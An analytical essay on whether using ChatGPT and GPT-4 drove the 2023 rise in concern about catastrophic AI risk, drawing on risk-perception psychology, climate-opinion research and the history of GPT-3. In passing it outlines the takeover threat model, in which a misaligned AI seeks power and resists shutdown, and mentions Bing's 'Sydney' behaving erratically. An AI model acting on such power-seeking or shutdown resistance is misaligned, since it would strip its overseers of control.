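# Did using ChatGPT and GPT-4 cause the 2023 rise in concern about AI risk?

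## What is being claimed, and what happened in 2023?

In 2023 the idea that artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe reached a far wider audience than before. Catastrophe here means mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Many people who worried about AI that year worried instead about other harms, such as fraud or lost jobs. Researchers had argued about catastrophic risk for years, mostly among themselves. By the end of 2023, hundreds of prominent people had signed open letters on the subject, one of the founders of modern AI research had left Google and begun to warn about the field, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration about AI safety.

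The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. One explanation for the rise in concern, suggested by this timing, is that people tried the systems and arguments that had sounded speculative began to feel concrete. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni gave a version of this explanation in Financial Advisor's *The year ChatGPT changed almost everything* (2023). She recalled that audiences at business events in 2022 asked her what artificial intelligence was. A year later they worried about whether it would "take over the world", a change she attributed to ChatGPT.

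She may well be right about her audiences. But "ChatGPT" in such a sentence can mean a program people used or a news story they followed, and the sentence is a claim about experience only if the word means the program.

### The systems

A large language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Its developers have it repeatedly guess the next word in a very large collection of writing, and after each round they adjust its internal numbers to make the right word more probable. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, which is one reason chatbots hallucinate (produce fluent statements that are false or made up).

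A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that ChatGPT's human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second program that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored higher.

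ChatGPT was free to use, and anyone could type a question and follow it up. Its underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, a descendant of 2020's GPT-3 that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022. Much of what the public gained in November was access to existing technology. OpenAI's own staff seem to have expected little of the tool. In an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

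GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5, though it still made up facts and made reasoning errors. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Access was more limited than for ChatGPT, since ordinary users needed a paid subscription and developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI also acknowledged that the difference between the two models "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. A subscriber who asked GPT-4 for a dinner recipe in March 2023 could easily have noticed no improvement and learned of it only by reading about the exam.

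### The older argument

The argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk is older than any of these products. The reference list of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first of the year's two open letters, includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and a 2022 report by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. The argument begins with the difficulty of giving a machine exactly the goal one has in mind. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, give the example of a program that is told to maximise its score in a racing game and may drive in circles collecting coins without ever finishing the course. A system far more capable than people, with a goal slightly different from theirs, would have reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to stop anyone from switching it off, because those things help with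 almost any goal. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), Hinton, an AI pioneer, put this step briefly, imagining machines that set their own sub-goals and arrive at "I need to get more power". People who try to correct a system that outmatches them may fail, and they may not get a second attempt.

Critics dispute every step of this. A chatbot is evidence mainly about one premise, that machines more capable than people may arrive soon enough to matter. It is much weaker evidence about whether those machines will have the wrong goals or whether attempts to correct them will fail, although a chatbot that misbehaves despite its makers' efforts provides a little evidence about control.

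### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the popular explanation has six parts, each leading to the next:

1. Access: a person is able to get at the system.
2. Use: the person types in questions and judges the answers.
3. Capability surprise: the system does something that the person had expected to be years away.
4. Shorter timelines: the person now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do, to arrive sooner.
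5. Belief in catastrophic risk: the person comes to think that such a system could bring about a disaster of the kind just described.
6. Public action: the person signs, speaks, testifies or legislates.

People can stop at any point between trying a chatbot and fearing AI. Someone can be amazed by GPT-4 and expect AGI within ten years but feel no fear, because they think a more capable machine will simply be more useful. Others were not amazed to begin with. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects press reactions from ChatGPT's first days, including a *New York Times* piece on the chatbot's "brilliance and weirdness" and one from *The Atlantic* that advised readers to treat it as a toy.

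People's feelings about AI risk can also change while their stated beliefs stay nearly the same. In *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that the chatbot had barely moved their timeline number, since they had seen other language models, but that it had made short timelines "feel a lot more real". A survey question asking for a date would have recorded almost no change in this person's answer, while a question about worry might have recorded one.

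Few users may complete all four links in the chain from use to public action. If, to invent a figure, half of those who reach each link pass it, one user in sixteen completes the chain. The shares multiply whatever their size, so the explanation could be wrong about the public at large and still be right about a few hundred people whom journalists and ministers listen to. If those people then warned everyone else, most of the newly worried would never have been frightened by a chatbot themselves. Whether use changed the minds of those who spoke first is therefore a separate question from whether it changed the minds of those who heard them.

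### Four ways of meeting a chatbot

Hands-on use means typing one's own questions and judging the answers. The user picks the questions and sees the failures along with the successes.

In a demonstration, someone other than the viewer uses the model, and that person has often chosen the examples. ITPro's *OpenAI announces multimodal GPT-4 promising “human-level performance”* reported that at the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman photographed a hand-drawn sketch of a website and had the model turn it into working code on a livestream. Viewers could not try this themselves because OpenAI had not released the image feature to the public.

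People also saw outputs that others had found strange enough to post online as screenshots and transcripts. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode, internally codenamed "Sydney", to its Bing search engine. *Should GPT exist?*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described a week in which new examples of its moody replies appeared every morning, including a declaration of love to a *New York Times* reporter.

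Description is learning about a capability or a risk from arguments, statistics, news or other people's testimony. Examples include the bar exam score and an interview in which a famous scientist explains why he is afraid.

These routes may not change a person's concern in the same direction. Someone who asks ChatGPT their own questions for an hour may see several blunders, whereas somebody has chosen what to show in a livestream or a popular screenshot, so a person could come away more alarmed from watching ChatGPT than from using it. Accounts of 2023 often do not distinguish between the routes. Time reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had a "visceral" reaction "upon encountering ChatGPT", which could mean that he used it or only that he saw or read about it. The Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* (2023) moves in three sentences from ChatGPT's release (misdated to December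 2022) to the public's realisation of what it could do, and then to growing fears of superintelligence, without giving evidence that the people who were afraid had used it.

### The events in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google |
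| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley, in England, for the AI Safety Summit |

The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, among others, had pressed for AI regulation before. Its letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and the Institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures. The drafters cited two papers about GPT-4, one of them OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for the statement that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general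 tasks", and mostly older work for the danger. This is what one would expect if new capabilities had revived old arguments, though the letter's evidence of those capabilities consists of papers describing them.

A signature does not show belief in catastrophe either. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories that spring, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted regulators and the public to pay attention to misinformation, fraud or reckless engineering. The study was coursework without peer review, based on a small sample of people who chose to reply, but it is enough to show that some people signed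 without believing in catastrophe. Struckman and Kupiec also report that the Future of Life Institute collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. If so, many of them must have had little or no time with the public version of GPT-4 before signing.

DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that Hinton had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so by May. Yet he told the BBC that development should not stop, because he expected more benefit than harm in the shorter term.

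He did sign the extinction statement at the end of May. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Because the statement names extinction and proposes no particular policy, signing it is better evidence of belief than signing the pause letter, but it is poor evidence of a recent change of belief. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement should help them do so. Some signatories may have held the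 view for years and spoken in May because others were willing to speak too, and public concern can rise sharply in this way without a change in private opinion.

By autumn, a little of the language had appeared in government documents. Most of the American *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) deals with matters like discrimination, workers' rights and national security, but its definition of the most dangerous models includes those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which both the United States and China agreed to, contains the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and refers to unintended problems of control. Neither document mentions how the officials behind it had encountered the technology.

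### What would count as evidence

The rise in concern came after ChatGPT's release, but this timing proves little about the effect of using it, because the warnings about AI risk also came after the release and can frighten people on their own. Better evidence would be individuals who were calm before they used ChatGPT and then became worried. If use caused the concern, heavier users should also worry more than lighter ones, and concern should lag in groups without access.

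Each of these tests has a weakness. People who rush to try a new chatbot probably differed from other people beforehand; they may like technology more, or have read more about its dangers. These differences could make chatbot use seem to raise or lower concern when it does neither. The best way to avoid this problem is an experiment that gives the chatbot to some people and withholds it from others. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, ran one with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people still had little or no experience of chatbots. A short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 lowered participants' fear of that chatbot and of AI in familiar uses such as medicine. It did not lower their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas, and it left their hopes for AI unchanged. For newcomers,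 a brief chat therefore had the opposite effect from the one the explanation predicts. The experiment does not show how weeks of probing GPT-4 would affect an expert.

The claim that using ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the rise in concern would be weaker if worry rose just as fast among people who had never used a chatbot, or if most of the people who were alarmed had become so before they had access. It would also be weaker if people said an article or a colleague had changed their minds, or if concern followed the dates of the warnings more closely than the dates of the products. These dates are hard to compare because GPT-4 was released eight days before the date on the pause letter, so a monthly poll cannot separate their effects.

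## Why might using a chatbot persuade where arguments had not?

The pause letter's case for danger came mostly from older work. If arguments that had been in print for years suddenly reached a wide audience in 2023, something other than their content had probably changed. Research on how people learn about danger gives some reason to think that first-hand experience could have raised concern, and almost as much reason to expect the opposite.

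### Worry and where it comes from

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the decision researcher Elke Weber asked why citizens and officials were so much less concerned about global warming than climate scientists were. She argued that worry, more than calculation, makes people take precautions. In her account, the mind handles danger in two ways. One is fast and automatic, and turns past experience into feelings, the way a bout of food poisoning puts a person off a dish. The other uses rules, such as those of probability, which people have to learn and then remember to apply. When the two disagree, people usually follow the feeling, so someone with a phobia of lifts may take the stairs despite knowing that lifts are safe.

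Global warming is the opposite case, in which calculation points to a serious danger but people don't feel it. Weber thought people could come to feel it in two ways. They can suffer bad consequences themselves, usually more than once, or they can try to picture the consequences from experts' statistics. She judged the first way more effective, but in 2006 people in many regions had suffered little that they would blame on warming. Climate scientists, by contrast, were trained in ways that made them readier to rely on a model's output, and some had seen the changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands themselves.

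Concern may have risen in 2023 because ChatGPT, a free website, let people experience advanced AI that most had known only through description. Weber suggested that simulations of future damage to people's own regions might similarly produce the alarm that descriptions of global warming had not.

She also warned that worry about one danger can displace worry about another. Argentine farmers who received a forecast of bad growing weather became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. A teacher whom ChatGPT alarms about homework might likewise worry less about human extinction. She added that worried people tend to take one protective step and then stop, because that step relieves their worry. Signing an open letter could be such a step.

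The theory fits 2023 less well than it first seems to. Weber's more effective route to concern is exposure to harm, and someone who asked ChatGPT for a poem was not harmed. In her examples, people whose experience has been harmless are less worried than people who have only read the statistics.

### What people learn from samples

One of those examples is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look up its side effects learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure, and some then refuse it. Doctors can read the same figure, but they also remember thousands of injections after which nothing happened, and they tend to recommend the vaccine strongly. Weber acknowledged that doctors also think about public health, so experience explains only part of the difference.

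People weigh rare events differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from samples, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes how experimenters isolate it with small gambles. Some participants see two buttons on a screen, each hiding a set of payoffs. Each click shows one payoff drawn at random, and participants can click as often as they like, for free, before making a single choice that counts. Others choose after reading the payoffs and their probabilities, without sampling. One problem offers a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, while most who sample take the gamble, as if the loss of 32 were less likely than it is.

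Weber reports a more striking split with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the decks were worth the same on average. Among people who saw a chart of the odds, 72% chose the safe deck, compared with 24% of those who turned over cards for themselves.

That 48-point difference is much larger than average. In the research that Hertwig and Wulff summarise, the average gap was 13.3 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less. It was 18.7 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options were risky. As a hypothetical example, if 40 in 100 readers chose as though a rare outcome hardly mattered, a 13-point gap would mean that about 53 in 100 samplers did.

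The main source of the gap is that people stop sampling early and so rely on small samples, according to *Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020). Someone who draws only five times will see an outcome with a 5% probability either never or in at least 20% of the draws. It is less clear whether people would still underweight a rare event after seeing it at its true frequency, and Aydogan and Gao call the earlier evidence mixed.

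Experience doesn't always make people bolder. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, had students learn 50/50 gambles by opening coloured doors on a screen. When the gambles involved losses, the students took fewer risks than they did after reading the same odds. The experiments support only the narrower claim that people who have seldom or never seen a bad outcome tend to act as if it won't happen.

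### A harm that users have not seen

Suppose that some harm occurs once in every 1,000 uses of a chatbot. After 100 uses each, about 90% of people will have seen no harm (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The other 10% will have seen it at least once in 100 uses, which is at least ten times its true rate, so they may well overestimate it. Hertwig and Wulff describe an extreme form of this as the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and never goes near a stove again, even a cold one. A population of users could therefore consist of many people who are too calm and a few who are too frightened.

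Rarer harms take much longer to notice. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if two in every 10,000 children have a seizure after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a doctor has to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one. No amount of use would be enough to observe human extinction, because nobody who had experienced it could report it.

A run of safe experiences can still be very reassuring. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate this with people who live beside Vesuvius and a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under the rule, if all *n* trials so far have been safe, the chance that the next one is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a hundred harmless conversations with a chatbot, that is 101/102, or about 99%. But the rule applies only if the next trial is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and the argument for catastrophic risk is about later systems with abilities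 that ChatGPT lacked. Although the hundred conversations are decent evidence about the next one, they are very weak evidence about a machine more capable than its users.

Unlike rare events, capability is visible in nearly every answer, so even a small sample is informative. Someone who sees GPT-4 solve seven of ten problems they thought no machine could solve has already learned something about what it can do. This difference removes most of the conflict between Weber's theory and the sampling experiments. Using a chatbot gives people many examples of capability and none of catastrophe, so it can persuade them that powerful AI is near while making AI feel safe. In the chain from access to public action, chatbot use should do most to make people surprised by AI's capabilities and shorten their timelines, but it may weaken the next step, belief in catastrophe.

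The order of events may also have mattered. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning influences people more at the start than after a series of safe experiences. ChatGPT had been public for nearly four months when the pause letter appeared, so its earliest users had time for many uneventful conversations first. By this reasoning, they should have been harder to frighten than people who heard the warnings before trying the program.

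This argument goes some way beyond what the experiments tested. They used gambles, in which the odds exist and somebody knows them. Hertwig and Wulff write that research on the gap is "mute" where people have neither experience of a danger nor a valid description of its probabilities. A first catastrophe caused by AI comes close to such a case.

### Vividness and distance

Two mental shortcuts could lead people to give a conversation with a chatbot more weight than it deserves. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic) and how dangerous it is by how they feel about it (the affect heuristic). Even a name can change that feeling. Weber cites a study in which reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used a scientific label for the same disorder. Before 2022, a phrase like "misaligned AI" probably brought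 few images to mind for most people, and a chatbot that answered them gave them something to picture.

Neither shortcut requires hands-on use, however. As Weber notes, people can recall examples from media coverage as well as from their own lives. Reading the transcripts of Bing's "Sydney" could make a disturbing chatbot easy to imagine, even for someone who had never opened Bing.

Psychological distance has a similar effect. People think about remote events abstractly and near ones concretely, and concrete thoughts evoke stronger feelings. Using a chatbot might make AGI feel closer without changing anyone's estimate of when it will arrive. That would fit the forum commenter whose feelings about short timelines changed more than their forecast did.

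*Multilevel predictors of climate change beliefs in Africa* describes a related habit, in which people rely on personal experience in place of scientific evidence and judge the global climate by local weather. Someone could similarly judge whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves by how a chatbot behaved that afternoon, which is much easier to assess. This could make them more concerned if the chatbot was hostile, or less concerned if it was polite and they took that as a sign that its makers had everything under control.

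### Familiarity

Novelty seems to make a danger feel larger. Weber summarises studies by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, among others, in which people judged dozens of hazards. Two qualities stood out. One was dread, which is high for dangers that seem catastrophic and uncontrollable, such as nuclear accidents. The other, which the researchers called "unknown risk", is high for dangers that are new or hard to detect, such as radiation and DNA technology. Familiarity lowers perceived risk, which Weber offers as a reason technical experts see less danger in nuclear power than the public does. Experts also know more about reactors and have chosen to work with them, so familiarity is unlikely to be the only reason.

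An AI that escapes human control would presumably rank high on both qualities, while ChatGPT would rank low on both after six months of daily use. Using the chatbot should calm people about AI in general if they regard the two as one technology, but only about chatbots if they regard them as separate. The experiment by Schmidt and colleagues fits the second pattern better, since a short chat did not lower fear of AI in speculative areas. A chatbot's mistakes might also calm people by making the technology look less capable.

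### What extreme weather did for climate concern

Weber expected that growing personal evidence of global warming would eventually be an "extremely effective teacher and motivator". Researchers have since tested this many times, and the average effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) pooled 302 results from 70 articles and found a correlation of 0.098 between experience and perception, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in perception between people. Simpler statistical models gave correlations between 0.05 and 0.07, and there were signs that some studies with weak effects had gone unpublished.

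Evidence that experience changes opinion depends a good deal on how researchers measure experience. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers. Of the 32 that used people's own reports of unusual weather or its effects, 27 found an association with their opinions about the climate. Results were mixed where researchers relied on weather records, and the few studies that followed opinion over time generally found little or no effect. Part of the reason is that people who already worry about warming are more likely to think they have experienced its effects. Existing concern about AI could likewise have influenced anyone who recalled at the end of 2023 that ChatGPT had alerted them to its risks.

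People who experience a flood also have to decide for themselves what caused it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how much of each population had faced seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, exposure did not predict support for climate policies, and the results for wildfires and heavy rain were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for climate beliefs and land area. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather did support the policies more. However, the exposure figures describe countries, not individuals, and, as Cologna and colleagues point out, supporting climate policy may lead people to blame climate change for extreme weather.

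Some researchers still find a stronger effect. *Aligning attitudes and actions* argues that living through extreme weather makes climate change "instantly tangible, visceral, and frightening", which is nearly the same as the popular explanation of the 2023 rise in concern about AI, with extreme weather in place of chatbots. But *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, which combines 25 polls and 171 academic studies, found that values and ideologies predicted belief far better than experience of extreme weather did. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) suggests that extreme weather may reinforce the opinions of people who are already worried. The Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* reports Sam Rowan's finding that natural disasters do not seem to produce climate policy reforms either.

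Unlike a flood, a clever answer from ChatGPT is not an instance of the harm itself, so one might expect chatbots to raise concern even less than floods do. But ChatGPT users know that AI produced the answer, whereas people who live through a flood may wonder whether climate change caused it. Users still need arguments for the doubtful connection between an impressive chatbot and a future system that people cannot control, so experience and argument may work better together than either does alone. The climate evidence gives this only patchy support. Cologna and colleagues found that exposure to heatwaves was more strongly associated with policy support among people who blamed climate change, but the reverse was true for floods and droughts.

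### An alarm that lets people speak

People may also have changed what they said in 2023 because of what they thought others believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on catastrophic AI risk, described this idea in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, using an experiment in which smoke enters a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups often sat still. Yudkowsky thinks those students had no real doubt about the smoke but feared looking foolish. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he observes that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone has heard it and nobody will lose face by walking out.

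Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no such alarm. Five years before an important invention arrives, he wrote, even scientists close to the work often think it is decades away, so people who wait for a signal that everybody accepts will wait too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes him on the choice this leaves: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

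On the discussion site MetaFilter, under the heading *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader of the essay objected that AI had the opposite problem and had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. That history of false promises gave people a reason to ignore the next milestone too. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the essay, notes that machines passed tests some had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess and Go, without most people concluding that AGI was near.

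ChatGPT may have served part of the purpose of an alarm, though it did not produce the agreement about AGI required by the standard Yudkowsky set five years before its release. Once it was famous, people could bring up the dangers of AI at work or in parliament and assume that listeners knew roughly what they were talking about. The extinction statement of May 2023 fits his description of an alarm better, since its organisers meant it to make such fears easier to voice. Either signal would work on people who had never used a chatbot, provided they knew that everyone else had heard of the chatbot or the statement.

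### Predictions that separate the theories

| Theory | Users compared with similar non-users | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Experience makes the danger feel real | Users worry more about catastrophe | Worry rises after a person's first serious use |
| Harmless use and familiarity reassure | Users worry less | Worry falls as use continues, especially among people who started before they heard the warnings |
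| Use teaches people about capability only | Users expect AGI sooner, but fear it more only if they already accepted the rest of the argument | Timelines shorten first, and worry follows in those who knew the argument |
| Vivid coverage is enough | Non-users who follow the news worry as much as users do | Worry rises after disturbing stories, whatever happens to use |
| A famous chatbot makes worry acceptable to voice | The two groups differ little in private | Public statements multiply while anonymous answers barely move |

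Several of these explanations could be true at once, because they may describe different people. Yoshua Bengio, who had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before ChatGPT existed, may have needed only a reason to think that the danger was close. Someone who had never heard the argument might have used the same chatbot and just found it helpful. If using a chatbot made one user in ten more worried and another one in ten less worried by the same amount, a survey comparing the average worry of users and non-users would show no difference, even though a fifth of the users had changed their minds.

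## Why did GPT-3 raise so little alarm in 2020?

OpenAI's GPT-3 surprised specialists in 2020 and generated most of a newspaper column that readers shared tens of thousands of times, but no wave of open letters or government summits followed. This suggests that encountering a surprisingly capable language model is not enough to make people fear AI. Whatever ChatGPT had that GPT-3 lacked could therefore help explain the later concern.

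### A paper, a waiting list and a newspaper column

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 in a research paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Earlier language models had usually needed thousands of training examples for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do a new task from just an instruction or a few examples in the request. It added three-digit numbers, unscrambled words and wrote short news articles that people had difficulty distinguishing from human writing. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

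The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the GPT-3 paper met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern remembered the consensus as disappointment that such a large and expensive model had gained so little on standard tests. Gwern was an enthusiast who felt vindicated, so opinion may have been less uniform than this account suggests.

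On 11 June OpenAI opened a private trial of an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers send text to a model and receive text back. People had to request access. OpenAI (2020) said it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology and would review each product before it went live. It considered products that let people generate unlimited text from any prompt especially open to misuse. A public chatbot that people could use to discuss anything is close to what OpenAI was discouraging.

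Even so, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by September, and Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) described the "tech community" as captivated. MIT Technology Review's July article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* quoted a developer with access who had tweeted that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future", but it also called the model "completely mindless" and doubted that it brought true intelligence any closer.

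Most other people could only read about GPT-3. On 8 September *The Guardian* published a column headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) describes how the newspaper produced it. A student, Liam Porr, gave GPT-3 an opening paragraph and instructions to explain why people have nothing to fear from AI. He generated eight articles, and the editor combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. Readers shared the column more than 46,000 times.

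The column even mentioned extinction. Its opening, which Laura Smith quoted in California Magazine, cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race" and tells readers not to worry. A large audience therefore encountered both a capable language model and the idea of human extinction in one column, two and a half years before the pause letter.

But this was a heavily edited demonstration. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained that an editor's note under the text revealed how much people had helped. Some readers told the newspaper that they could not judge how much of the writing came from GPT-3. They had no easy way to check, whereas a sceptical reader of a ChatGPT transcript in 2023 could open the website and ask the same question.

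### Those who took GPT-3 as a warning

A small group drew much larger conclusions from GPT-3. Researchers had already found that a model's errors at predicting text fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, training data and computing power. If the curve continued, they could estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before building it. Gwern had expected the gains to fade at about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and stayed on the curve.

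Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that a simple network will become generally intelligent if it is large enough and trained on enough varied data. On that view, when AGI arrives depends less on scientific breakthroughs, which are hard to predict, than on money and computer chips. Gwern called GPT-3 "scary" because its design was two years old and its training crude, which left obvious room for improvement. Gwern also argued that AI researchers' reassurances about risk were worthless, because the researchers would give them whether or not the hypothesis was true.

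Others took the curves seriously in more measured terms. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, projected GPT-3's test results forward to larger models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, said participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from increasing the size of the model and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue. In early 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* described the link between size and performance as often "lawful". People could accept all of this without thinking that AI would be dangerous. Gwern still called scaling a minority view in May 2022.

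Gwern reached this conclusion partly through hands-on use. He advises readers to look at samples of GPT-3's writing because test scores do not convey what working with it is like, and he says the public began to notice once people "could experiment with it live". But seeing a scaling curve requires a chart of results from a series of models, so the evidence for faster progress came largely through description rather than use. Gwern also already knew the theory, whereas someone who asked GPT-3 for a poem without knowing it had less reason to think about what a model a hundred times larger would do.

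### From completing text to following instructions

GPT-3 was also awkward to use because it continued whatever text a user supplied. Given a request to explain vaccines to a child, it might continue with a list of similar requests, because such requests appear in lists on the web. To get an answer reliably, users learned to write the beginning of a document in which an answer would naturally come next. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 solved examples before the question. On one trivia test, examples raised GPT-3's score from 64.3% to 71.2%.

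In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to respond to plain requests. They had 40 contractors write examples of good responses and rank the model's outputs, and they called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI later used much the same method for ChatGPT.

Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples to help it follow instructions, so better prompting roughly doubled how often raters preferred GPT-3, from about 15% to 29%. Anyone with access to GPT-3 and the patience to learn how to prompt it could therefore already get some of what people later admired in chatbots.

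The raters judged how well a response met a request, not raw ability. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension, and the researchers changed the training to limit these losses. InstructGPT was more accurate on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt. Its answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A newcomer trying both would probably have thought InstructGPT much smarter, although most of the difference was in how readily it followed instructions.

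### One engineer's conversations with LaMDA

By 2022 at least one person had found talking to a modern chatbot deeply unsettling. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been working with LaMDA, a conversational model closed to the public. In June he told *The Washington Post* that he believed it was sentient, meaning it had feelings. According to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022), he said he would have taken it for a child of seven or nine "that happens to know physics" if he hadn't known what it was. Google replied that its reviewers had found no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it".

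Outside experts criticized Lemoine's claim more harshly. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts", and that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Marcus pointed out that ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, had also convinced some people that it was human. The researchers then argued about whether AI companies had encouraged such mistakes with inflated claims, but they hardly mentioned catastrophe in that argument.

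Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA were the kind of experience that the popular explanation of 2023 relies on, but they changed his mind about whether LaMDA was sentient, not about whether AI was dangerous. Whether a machine is sentient doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, since one with no feelings could still escape human control. The experts could therefore be right that LaMDA wasn't sentient without having addressed catastrophic risk.

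The ridicule may nonetheless have discouraged other people that summer from saying that talking to a language model had made them uneasy. Newspaper readers could not question LaMDA themselves, so they had to rely on the transcripts Lemoine leaked and on experts, almost all of whom thought he had fooled himself.

### A familiar model in a chat window

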